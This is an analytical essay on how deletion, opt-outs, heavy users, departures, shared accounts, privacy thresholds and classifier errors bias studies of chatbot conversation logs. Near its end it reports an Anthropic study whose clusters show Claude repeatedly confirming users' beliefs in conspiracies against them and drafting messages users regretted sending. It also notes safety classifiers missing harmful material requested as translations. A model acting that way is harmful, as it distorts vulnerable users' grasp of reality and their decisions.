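When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the text and separated it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit for Claude. Anthropic may also de-identify personal data for research or statistics and keep the result for longer.

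OpenAI's 2025 study left out deleted conversations, and Anthropic doesn't say how Clio treats them. Deletion probably removes more chats from a study that looks back over a year than from one that samples the past week, because users have had more time to delete the older chats.

Users can also choose in advance to have a chat disappear. A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history unless they save it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company doesn't train on these chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Claude's version, the incognito chat, is available on every plan, and Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*.

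Neither company makes clear whether its researchers study these chats. Chatterji and colleagues list users who opted out of training among their exclusions, but not individual chats that OpenAI has promised not to train on.

People often delete chats just to tidy up, but deletion also hides a chat from a partner or parent who picks up the phone, whereas the training setting only keeps text out of the company's future models. Many users have something to hide, since a third of those in DuckDuckGo's survey tell chatbots things they keep from other people.

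*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) compared how willing people were to use chatbots with different privacy controls. Participants liked deletion best and anonymous sessions about as much. They liked the training opt-out much less than deletion (coefficient −1.163, odds ratio 0.31). Only 14% of the participants who were shown the opt-out had used it in earlier emotional conversations, and participants found it technically complex. The study measured preferences and didn't count deleted chats, but it suggests that people with something painful to discuss will use deletion or anonymity more often than the training opt-out.

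Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations are sensitive, and that users delete 40% of those and 10% of the rest. The log would then contain 60 sensitive conversations and 8,910 others, so a study of it would find a sensitive rate of 0.67%, a third below the true rate of 1%.

When sensitive conversations are rare, the log figure is roughly the true rate times the ratio of the two survival rates, here 60% / 90%. The total amount of deletion therefore matters much less than the difference between the two groups:

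| Sensitive chats deleted | Other chats deleted | Sensitive share in the log (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.00% |
| 40% | 10% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 10% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.49% |

The case in the last row is plausible. Someone who treats a chatbot as a friend may keep those conversations to reread but delete old shopping questions, and the log would then overstate how common companionship conversations are.

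Deletion can also create a false trend. If Chatterji and colleagues removed deleted chats only when they drew their sample, users had more than a year to delete the oldest conversations but only days or weeks to delete the newest. Suppose that, as in the example, users have deleted 40% of sensitive conversations and 10% of others from the oldest month, but so far only 5% and 1% from the newest. The share of sensitive conversations in the log would then rise from 0.67% to 0.96%, although the true rate was 1% throughout.

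### Logged-out visitors and minors

People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also opt out of having their chats used for training, and OpenAI saves that choice in the browser. The 2025 study left out all logged-out use, whatever the visitor had chosen. Some of these visitors just want a quick answer without creating an account, and including them would add mostly trivial questions to a sample. Others may stay logged out because they don't want a record of what they ask, and they would add more sensitive questions, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Claude's incognito chats keep a conversation out of the user's history, but they require an account, so the user isn't anonymous to Anthropic.

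Adding logged-out conversations to a study would bring back some of the children and banned users whom the other rules exclude, without labels to identify them. A visitor without an account hasn't declared an age and may have had an earlier account banned.

OpenAI's sample leaves out users who say they are minors, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 stays in and counts as a young adult. The adult figures therefore probably include some minors, and the minors who are missing are the more honest ones, or perhaps those whose parents helped set up the account. If minors who lie about their age also use the chatbot differently, even a separate study of declared minors would be biased.

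Many people below the cut-off probably use ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, and use is unlikely to drop sharply at 17. Researchers have good reasons not to analyse children's conversations without consent, but the exclusion means that the 1.9% figure is not evidence of how often teenagers seek emotional support from ChatGPT. Surveys of teenagers are a better source for that. Anthropic's account of Clio doesn't mention an age rule.

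OpenAI notes that parents' settings may limit whether a young person can change the training option, so the choice recorded on the account is not always the user's own.

### Banned accounts

Chatterji and colleagues excluded both deactivated and banned accounts, though the people who held them can be very different. Someone may deactivate an account out of boredom, while a provider bans an account for breaking its rules. Excluding banned accounts also removes from the sample everything those people wrote before the ban.

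Some banned accounts don't belong in a study of people. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, describe a network of automated accounts that Anthropic discovered with Clio and removed for producing search-engine spam. But a ban can also remove someone who used a chatbot to plan violence or harass an ex-partner, and a study of harm would need to count such people.

Many people try to get round a chatbot's rules, usually without malicious intent. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, just over a quarter of regular users had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. They were about equally likely to cite entertainment, curiosity about its limits or a wish for specific information. If providers ban some people for this, the banned group will include many who were merely curious.

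Anthropic used safety flags to drop some Claude.ai conversations from its September 2025 report, but flags of this kind make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared the company's safety classifiers with Clio's ratings and found that the two agreed fairly well across clusters of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). However, the classifiers wrongly flagged some job seekers asking about their résumés and some players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and they sometimes missed harmful material when the user asked for a translation. Removing flagged conversations therefore excludes some harmless ones and still leaves some harmful ones in the sample.

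The provider often still has the text of conversations left out of a usage study. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. It may also use the conversations to train models for its safety team. A separate version of Clio can link safety results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see those linked results. Anthropic could therefore report roughly how many conversations of each kind it had flagged and left out, without adding them to the usage study.

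### Do people who withhold their data differ?

So far, the link between withholding data and distress is mostly plausible speculation, and there is some evidence against it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a small qualitative study from 2026, observed students who could opt out of training through a privacy panel. Four opted out, and those who explained why saw it as an easy way to protect their information from future use. Five kept sharing, including one who had already removed the sensitive details and another who first wanted to opt out but changed their mind after reading the description. None gave a reason related to distress, though a study this small could easily have missed a link.

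Users can also protect their privacy while their chats remain in the usage data. Among the 763 people in Grosse and Ebert's survey who used chatbots in their leisure time, 13% always edited sensitive details out of their messages, and about a quarter never did. Changing a name rarely changes the topic of a conversation, so this editing has little effect on a study that counts topics. Another 37% said they didn't enter sensitive information at all. Grosse and Ebert caution that people may not notice when they do, and give the example of a user who mentions having depression while asking for advice.

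*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports on 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories and were then asked for their histories from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The 425 who agreed had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the other 342 had 0.259, a difference well within chance. This suggests that willingness to share need not depend on how much people use a chatbot. But everyone in the comparison had already shared once, so the most reluctant people were missing from both groups, and the comparison didn't cover distress.

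*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), first released as *The Rise of AI Companions*, measured well-being in a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that other users have created. Participants had used it for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. They received $4 for the survey and another $20 if they donated chats, which meant installing a browser extension, exporting the conversations and removing anything they didn't want to share. About one in five (237 people) did so, supplying 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages.

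Only 11.8% of the full sample named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers' models classed as companionship. If the study had relied on the multiple-choice question alone, it would have missed most of this companionship use.

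People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall (a coefficient of 0.27). But at a given intensity, people who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest (−0.48, 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.25). This negative association was stronger among those who used the chatbots more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. These two results are less secure because they appeared only when participants named companionship as their main use, not when the researchers inferred it from the descriptions.

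In the donated chats, a larger share of companionship sessions was again associated with lower well-being (−0.27), but the positive association with intensity disappeared. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that doing so made up for the lower well-being associated with a small social circle. They surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether companionship use makes people unhappy or unhappy people seek it out.

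They also tested which participants were more likely to donate their chats. The text of their supplement describes donors as more intensive users, but the caption of the regression table describes them as less intensive. The coefficients support the caption:

| Trait, holding the others constant | Coefficient | Odds of donating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interaction intensity | −0.57 | 0.57 |
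| Higher self-disclosure | 0.38 | 1.46 |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 | 0.83 |
| Longer use of the platform | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| Being single | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Companionship as main use | −0.02 | 0.98 |

Each multiplier is for a one-unit increase on its scale, and the last coefficient is indistinguishable from zero. The text's claim could still hold in a simple comparison of donors with non-donors, because intensity may be correlated with other traits in the table, but Zhang and colleagues cite the regression to support it.

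So unhappier people and those who confided more in the chatbots were more willing to hand over their conversations, the opposite of what we would expect if distress made people secretive. But donating chats differs from opting out of sharing them. These participants checked their chats and then gave them to university researchers for money, whereas ChatGPT users share theirs with a company by default and have to act to stop. Donors could also leave out their most painful conversations.

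Intensive users were the least likely to donate their chats at equal levels of the other traits, and the negative association between companionship and well-being seemed strongest among them. This is more of a problem for the study itself. Zhang and colleagues adjust for who donated with a Heckman correction, a statistical model of selection, but the model leaves out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being.

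## Heavy users, occasional users and people who stopped

Intensive users may be reluctant to donate their chats to researchers, but they account for many of the conversations in a provider's own log. So even if nobody is missing from the log, a reader who mistakes a share of conversations for a share of people will misjudge how common something is among users.

### Messages, conversations and people

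Suppose that in one month, 990 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have two conversations each and the other ten have 200 each. The light users produce 1,980 conversations and the heavy users 2,000, so 1% of users produce about half the conversations.

If a tenth of each heavy user's conversations show distress and nobody else's do, distress appears in 200 of the 3,980 conversations, or 5%, but affects only 1% of people. If instead 20 light users each have one conversation that shows distress and the heavy users have none, distress appears in 0.5% of conversations and affects 2% of people. Distress therefore looks ten times as common in the first case as in the second when measured by conversations, but half as common when measured by people.

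Both counts are correct. A company needs the share of conversations to know how often its chatbot has to respond to distress, but most questions about social effects, such as how many people a chatbot might be harming, require the share of people.

Counting messages can give yet another result. If the heavy users' distressed conversations had 40 messages each and all other conversations had ten, distress would account for 8,000 of 45,800 messages, or 17%.

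Statisticians call the underlying problem length-biased sampling: the more of something a person or conversation contains, the more likely a random draw is to land on it. In a random sample of conversations, someone with 200 conversations is a hundred times as likely to turn up as someone with two. The average person in the example has about four conversations a month. But if we draw a conversation at random and ask how many its author had, the average is the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts:

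(990 × 2² + 10 × 200²) / (990 × 2 + 10 × 200) = 403,960 / 3,980 ≈ 101

So the typical user has two conversations, while the average conversation comes from someone with about a hundred.

This matters a lot for the best-known figure about emotional use. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If 1.9% of those were about relationships and personal reflection, that makes 342 million messages. They could have come from 342 million people who sent one each, which is nearly half of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or from 3.4 million people who sent a hundred each, which is about 0.5%. The truth is surely somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the published share. The share of messages is "fairly small", as Chatterji and colleagues say, but the share of users who sent them may not be.

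The length of the study period also affects counts of people. Suppose the light users in the example each have their two conversations at random times in a four-week month. Each then has a 44% chance of appearing in any given week, while the heavy users appear every week. A one-week study would include about 433 light users and ten heavy ones, so heavy users would make up 2.3% of the people in it instead of 1%. Any figure for "weekly users" overrepresents frequent users in this way.

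### What OpenAI's samples count

Because Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation for their main sample, someone with ten short chats counts ten times as much as someone with one long chat. They also drew two samples from the roughly 130,000 users for whom they had employment categories. One has 1.58 million messages and represents each user in proportion to how much they write. The other has at most six messages per user, so it gives nearly everyone the same weight. They used these two samples mainly to compare groups of users, and equal weights suit comparisons such as managers with engineers.

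For Signals, OpenAI samples messages directly, so a 200-message conversation counts a hundred times as much as a two-message one. The effect on each topic's reported share depends on how long conversations about it are. For example, if 1.9% of conversations were about relationships and they ran three times as long as the rest, they would contain about 5.5% of all messages. If they ran half as long, they would contain about 1%.

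The table shows the results of these ways of counting for the invented case, assuming that every conversation has ten messages and that every message in a distressed conversation shows distress.

| What the study reports | Ten heavy users, distressed in a tenth of conversations | Twenty light users, one crisis each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all messages or conversations | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of messages, taking six per user | 0.1% | 1% |
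| Share of users with distress among their six messages | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of users with any distress (the truth) | 1% | 2% |

Sampling six messages per user catches almost all the light users in crisis, because the crisis takes up half of their messages. It misses more than half of the heavy users in crisis, because the crisis appears in only a tenth of their messages and the chance that six random messages all miss it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a problem that appears in one message in a hundred, that chance is 94%. To have a 95% chance of catching a problem that appears in a tenth of a person's messages, a researcher would need to sample 29 of that person's messages. Sampling the same number of messages from everyone can therefore still undercount heavy users whose problems appear in a small share of their messages.

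Outsiders can't use OpenAI's Signals data to count affected people. In the data dictionary for version 1.0, every result is either a share of messages or a ranking by messages per person. The sample is 100,000 messages a month. At the volume of June 2025, that is roughly one message in 800,000, so even someone who sent 100 messages a day would have only about a 1 in 260 chance of appearing in a given month. OpenAI also separates the messages from the accounts before classifying them. OpenAI itself can count people, as it did in its estimates of mental-health emergencies.

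### The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode

One OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), did follow individual heavy users. It examined "affective" use, meaning use for emotional reasons such as seeking support or managing a mood. The team included researchers from the MIT Media Lab, but OpenAI's staff analyzed the logs. The researchers concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time, because they expected speech to produce more emotional use than text.

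Each day from late 2024, the researchers identified the 1,000 users who had sent the most Advanced Voice messages. Anyone who made this list even once counted as a "power user" for the rest of the study. A random sample of Advanced Voice users served as the control group.

They then ran 25 classifiers over the conversations. Five broad ones checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. If a broad classifier found something, narrower ones checked, for example, whether the user was seeking emotional support or the chatbot was using a pet name such as "honey". In all, they made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

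Power users set off every classifier more often than the control group, and they set off some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at the power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people. Most of them still rarely or never set off most of the classifiers. The top tenth did so regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

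This is good evidence that emotional use is very uneven, even among people who talk to ChatGPT a lot. It doesn't show how many ChatGPT users are in this position, because the researchers set the group's size by admitting 1,000 people a day. The top tenth is also a tenth of an extreme group, not of all users. The researchers ranked people separately on each classifier, so the top tenth for seeking support may be different people from the top tenth for pet names. The share of power users with at least one frequent emotional pattern could therefore be well above a tenth.

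Results for voice may not carry over to people who type. In an earlier set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers for emotional cues were triggered three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But in a randomized trial that ran alongside the log study, people assigned to voice did not clearly show more emotional cues, which suggests that people who want emotional contact choose voice. Power users of voice are therefore unusual both in how much they use ChatGPT and in having chosen voice, and someone who types to it for six hours a day might never be included in the group.

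Power users and the control group differed much less in the study's survey than in its log analysis. The survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely than the control group to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority in either group held these views. The gap may be small partly because of who answered. The survey popped up on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice was at first available only on phones, so someone who only spoke to ChatGPT on a phone would not have seen it. Participation was also voluntary, and Phang and colleagues warn of selection bias.

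The survey is more useful as a check on the classifiers. About 400 respondents had mostly English conversations. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad emotional classifiers more often, so the classifiers seem to detect something that users would recognise.

Phang and colleagues also checked whether power users became more emotional over time. For each person, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. The share stayed flat or fell for most people, but rose for a small group. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

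The mostly flat or falling lines are less reassuring than they look. The analysis covers only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the power users, so it leaves out anyone who had a few intense days and then stopped. People also entered the study on a day of exceptionally heavy use, and because use varies from day to day, most will then drift back towards their normal level. If their most intense days were also their most emotional ones, the emotional share would tend to fall after they entered, whatever effect ChatGPT had on them. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their entry rule may have biased some of what they observed.

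Heavy users also tend to have longer conversations, which give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of messages and one flag marked the whole conversation, it would wrongly mark 1% of ten-message conversations but 18% of 200-message ones. When Phang and colleagues adjusted the trial data for length, the heaviest users' scores came down somewhat, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In their log analysis, the classifiers judged each conversation as a whole, so errors may not build up in quite this way.

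### Heavy users of Bing Copilot

Heavy use doesn't look emotional everywhere. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tracked users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April through September 2024. They excluded anyone who had a conversation between January and March, so the remaining users were probably new.

Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample would have contained very few frequent users. Hicke and Tomlinson instead picked about 250 people who were active on one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. Roughly half of the sample was active on 26 days or more, a far larger share than among Copilot users in general, so averages across the whole sample would be misleading. But the sample allows much better comparisons between light and heavy users than a random sample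 of the same size.

They put users active on one to ten days in a low-activity group and those active on 26 or more in a high-activity group. The high-activity group wrote longer sentences and used Copilot more for professional and creative work. Here are some of the topics:

| Share of conversations | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
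| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Small talk and chat about the bot | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Small talk was less common among the most active Copilot users, which seems to conflict with the findings about ChatGPT's voice mode. But the two studies define heavy use very differently. In the Copilot study it meant being active on 26 days out of six months, or about once a week, whereas Phang and colleagues selected people who ranked among the top 1,000 on a single day. Copilot was also a text chatbot attached to a search engine, and small talk is only a rough stand-in for emotional use. A question about a panic attack, for example, would probably be counted under health, which was more common in the high-activity group. It would be a mistake to treat heavy users as one kind of person across products, or even within one.

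Hicke and Tomlinson found that high-activity Copilot users already differed from other users in their first conversations, rather than picking up their habits gradually. When they compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days, they found very little change. The complexity of people's messages rose by 6–10% over their time on Copilot, but differences between activity groups were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large as those within individuals, mostly because new users arrived with different habits.

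An increase in emotional conversations on a chatbot would not show that the chatbot was making its users more emotional, because different people may have joined. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that their averages can also hide individuals who change in opposite directions. The averages could therefore hide a small group of users who became dependent.

Because the data stop on 30 September, the low-activity group mixes people who tried Copilot once and left, people who use it every few weeks, and people who joined in mid-September and may since have become daily users. This mix probably doesn't explain the differences between the groups. Later arrivals tended to write more complex messages, so having more of them in the low-activity group should have narrowed the gap.

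Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, the public collection on which OpenAI and Anthropic tested their classifiers. Even WildChat's low-activity users resembled Copilot's most active ones, with programming making up 14.5% of their conversations and creative writing 21.6%. Much of the full collection doesn't look like conversation, because 39% of it consists of templates, meaning texts that share their first 500 characters with at least 99 others. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of the templates by using only data from before September 2024.

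Providers have therefore tested their classifiers on text that is unusually similar to heavy users' messages, and the classifiers may do worse on the short, vague messages of occasional users. Hicke and Tomlinson had this problem with their measure of whether a conversation had achieved its purpose. Two people who labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations agreed only 62% of the time. Many disagreements were about conversations with no clear task, such as one in which the user typed only "Hi", though saying "Hi" may be the whole purpose for someone who wants company.

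### People who stopped

Survivorship bias arises when researchers observe only the people who kept using a product. It can make users seem to change when nobody has. Suppose 100 people sign up together, 80 of whom send one message a day and 20 of whom send ten. The average is 2.8. If 60 of the light users leave, the average among those who remain is 5.5, almost double, although each of them sends as many messages as before.

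Chatterji and colleagues found that average daily messages per weekly active user had grown in every group of people who signed up around the same time. They attribute the growth to better models and to people slowly finding new uses. Departures of light users could have produced some of the growth, because the average leaves out people who have stopped, but not all of it. The earliest users' total messages fell somewhat during 2023, began to rise again in late 2024, and were higher than ever by mid-2025. People leaving can't increase a total, so some of those who stayed or came back must have been writing more.

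OpenAI's June 2026 claim that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up is harder to judge. The company compared each user's latest 28 days with their first 28, using a 0.1% sample of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. It doesn't say whether people who later quit count as zero or drop out of the average, which affects what the 50% means. Since the data end in May, only accounts from the first six or seven weeks can have reached six months. OpenAI also reports that users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. That number is cumulative, so it can't fall, even for someone who now uses the chatbot for only one task.

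The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index sampled conversations from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and the success rate was about 5 percentage points higher for the longer-standing users.

Experienced users might simply bring easier tasks, so Anthropic then compared people within the same narrow kind of task, such as corporate financial analysis. The gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further adjustment for factors such as the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that people may be getting better at using Claude through practice.

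According to the paper, the result also suffers from survivorship bias, because the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude. The adjustments don't correct for this, because they only compare people who still use it. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 70%. If 70% of the more successful users and 30% of the others are still around six months later, those who remain will average 74%, a 4-point gain even though no one has learned anything.

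Quitting alone could explain the whole gap only if the two kinds of user quit at very different rates. But Anthropic also notes that early adopters may have differed from the start, for instance because many were programmers, and both effects could contribute to the gap. The Copilot results also make learning look less important. Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same individuals over time, which Anthropic did not do, and found that the share of tasks completed rose by no more than 2%. Their measure of completion was weak and their data are from 2024, so practice could still matter more on Claude. On this evidence, though, selection looks at least as likely as learning to explain the gap.

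Survivorship bias could make chatbots' social effects look either better or worse than they are. Imagine that 100 lonely people start talking to a chatbot every evening. After six months, 40 have made friends and lost interest, 40 have stopped because the chatbot made them feel worse, and 20 are still lonely and still talking to it. Researchers studying long-standing users would see only those 20. They might conclude that chatbots keep people lonely, because they missed the 40 who made friends. Or they might find the 20 fairly content with their chatbot and conclude that it does no harm, because they missed the 40 who felt worse.

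A provider can see when someone stopped using an account, and could at least report how many people stop and what their last conversations were about. It usually can't see why they stopped. Surveys of current users can't show this either, because they leave out people who have stopped. The Character.AI survey, for example, required more than a month of use, so it missed anyone who left after a bad first week.

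### Several accounts, or several people on one

Usage logs count accounts rather than people, so their user totals are probably somewhat too high. A small excess hardly matters in a total such as 700 million weekly users, but it can matter more in figures on heavy and vulnerable users.

Suppose the ten heavy users in the first example each divide their conversations evenly between two accounts. The log now contains 1,010 accounts, 20 of which show distress, so the rate per account is about 2%, while the true rate per person is 1%. The share of conversations is still 5%. Each heavy user also appears to have only half as many conversations, and might fall below a study's cut-off for heavy use. If someone keeps one account for work and another for private matters, they will appear in the log as two people, one who never seems troubled and one who seems to talk mostly about their troubles.

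Account sharing, by contrast, can make crises look more common than they are. If all 1,000 people shared accounts in pairs, and the 20 light users in crisis belonged to different pairs, 20 of 500 accounts would show a crisis, or 4% instead of 2%. A family of four on one subscription can also look like a single heavy user with an unusual mix of questions about homework, taxes and heartbreak. The account may list a parent's age when a child is typing.

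WildChat is an extreme case because it identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Someone who uses the chatbot at home and then at a café is counted as two users, while everyone in an office can be counted as one. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson dropped addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed fewer than 0.2% of the addresses (3,099) but about a fifth of the conversations. Some of those addresses probably belonged to offices or automated programs. Others may have belonged to individuals who talked to the chatbot all day, and they can't be distinguished from the rest by volume alone.

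Copilot's combination of logins and cookies is more reliable, but it counts someone who abandons an account and opens a new one as two people, one who quit and one who just arrived. In a comparison like Anthropic's, this puts experienced people among the newcomers, which would make the benefit of experience look smaller than it is. A study of how distress develops over months would also miss the earlier history of anyone who opened a new account after a ban or to get away from old conversations.

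## Rare and vulnerable cases in aggregated results

Someone who keeps a single account, leaves every setting alone and never deletes a chat can still be missing from a provider's published results. Providers hide results about small groups to protect privacy, and their classifiers mislabel some conversations. Both problems matter most for rare cases, such as suicidal crises and psychotic episodes, which appear in a small share of any week's conversations.

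### Groups too small to show

A privacy threshold is the minimum number of users or conversations that a group must contain before a provider shows results about it. The minimum in OpenAI's employment data is 100 users. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a sample with 99 anaesthesiologists, who would either be left out of the results or counted under a broader heading such as medical professionals.

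A group of 99 sounds negligible, but the sample had only about 130,000 users. If it mirrored ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, 99 people in it would stand for about 530,000 worldwide. (Chatterji and colleagues caution that it may not be representative.)

Placing a small group under a broader heading keeps it in the totals but hides how it differs from the rest. Suppose 10% of the 99 anaesthesiologists had written about burnout, against 2% of 1,901 other medical professionals. The combined figure would be 2.4%, which is correct but obscures the fivefold difference between the two rates. Groups also shrink quickly when a query combines traits. A sample may include 2,000 nurses, far above the threshold, but the number who are under 26 and have written about self-harm may fall below it.

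Anthropic's Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts and conversations for each cluster, so one person's 300 conversations about being followed can't form a cluster, however alarming they are. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, as anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio removes such details from its summaries. This seems to work, since an audit of 5,000 conversations found no clusters with private data. But if self-harm were spreading at one small school, an analyst might see only a cluster about students under stress.

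Suppose a pattern occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A random sample of 100,000 will contain about ten cases, and usually between four and 17. With a hypothetical minimum cluster size of 25 conversations, the pattern would almost never get its own cluster. The ten conversations might form a small cluster that Clio drops, or end up in a larger cluster of similar conversations whose title describes the majority. Clio's 94% accuracy on artificial transcripts doesn't show that it can detect patterns this rare, because misplacing every case would lower its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

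A larger sample makes the pattern more likely to reach the minimum. The outside groups in Anthropic's pilot each had roughly 250,000 conversations, which would contain about 25 cases and give the pattern about an even chance. A million conversations would contain about 100 cases. A provider that already knows which pattern to look for can also write a classifier for it and publish a single rate without needing a cluster, though the classifier's errors would affect that rate.

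### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose 0.1% of conversations show a crisis. A classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations there are 1,000 real cases, of which it catches 800. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 ordinary conversations. The measured rate is

0.1% × 80% + 99.9% × 0.1% = 0.18%

The classifier's estimate is nearly double the true crisis rate, and 56% of the conversations it flags show no crisis, even though it classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly. A larger sample would bring back a suppressed group but would not reduce this error.

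The same classifier behaves very differently as the true rate changes:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 56% |
| 0.2% | 0.26% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 11% |

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of crisis conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would overstate the crisis rate when the true rate is below about 0.5% and understate it when the true rate is higher. It would also make differences look smaller than they are. If crises doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the measured rate would rise by only 44%. If a vulnerable group had three times the true rate of everyone else (0.3% against 0.1%), its measured rate would be less than twice theirs. A provider could therefore publish an overall rate that is too high and still understate the gap between the vulnerable group and everyone else.

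### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The fullest account of rare and worrying conversations in a provider's log is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't feel that way, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

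A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation could have such an effect. They rated three kinds, each from none to severe:

- **Reality distortion potential.** It is mild if the AI lets a mistaken statistic pass, and severe if it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
- **Value judgement distortion potential.** It is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI.
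- **Action distortion potential.** It is severe if the user leaves many decisions, in different areas of life, to the AI.

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. Severe vulnerability includes an acute crisis or an imminent threat to someone's safety.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233 (7.35%), which Claude Opus 4.5 then rated. The screening also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that an AI shouldn't empower someone to do harm. The results may therefore omit a user who believes a neighbour is persecuting them and plans to hurt that neighbour.

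| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that reality distortion had happened | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that action distortion had happened | 0.018% | 270 |

Severe value judgement and action distortion potential were less common than severe reality distortion potential, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

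The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. The figure was roughly 5% each for society and culture and for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many programmers use the chat app. If half of the software conversations moved to a coding agent, the overall rate could rise by up to a quarter even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

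Conversations with more severe vulnerability had disempowerment potential more often, and those with that potential were more likely to show signs that disempowerment had actually happened. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with those signs. This fits the worry that chatbots do most harm to people who are already struggling, but the same model rated both vulnerability and disempowerment from the same text. Long conversations also leave more room for both a crisis and bad advice to appear, and many of the severe clusters describe conversations with dozens or even hundreds of exchanges.

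The clusters give a clearer idea of what the rates refer to. In one, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and treated technical glitches as proof. In another, users sent Claude-drafted messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it. A cluster about abuse includes minors with no safe way to report it, which suggests that some children are in the data.

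Sharma and colleagues sorted 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability into 562 clusters, an average of 56 conversations each. Clusters for most of the other patterns averaged about the same size. Fifty-six conversations is about 1 in 27,000 of the full sample, so a pattern much rarer than that would probably not get its own description, even in a study of 1.5 million conversations.

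### How firm the Claude figures are

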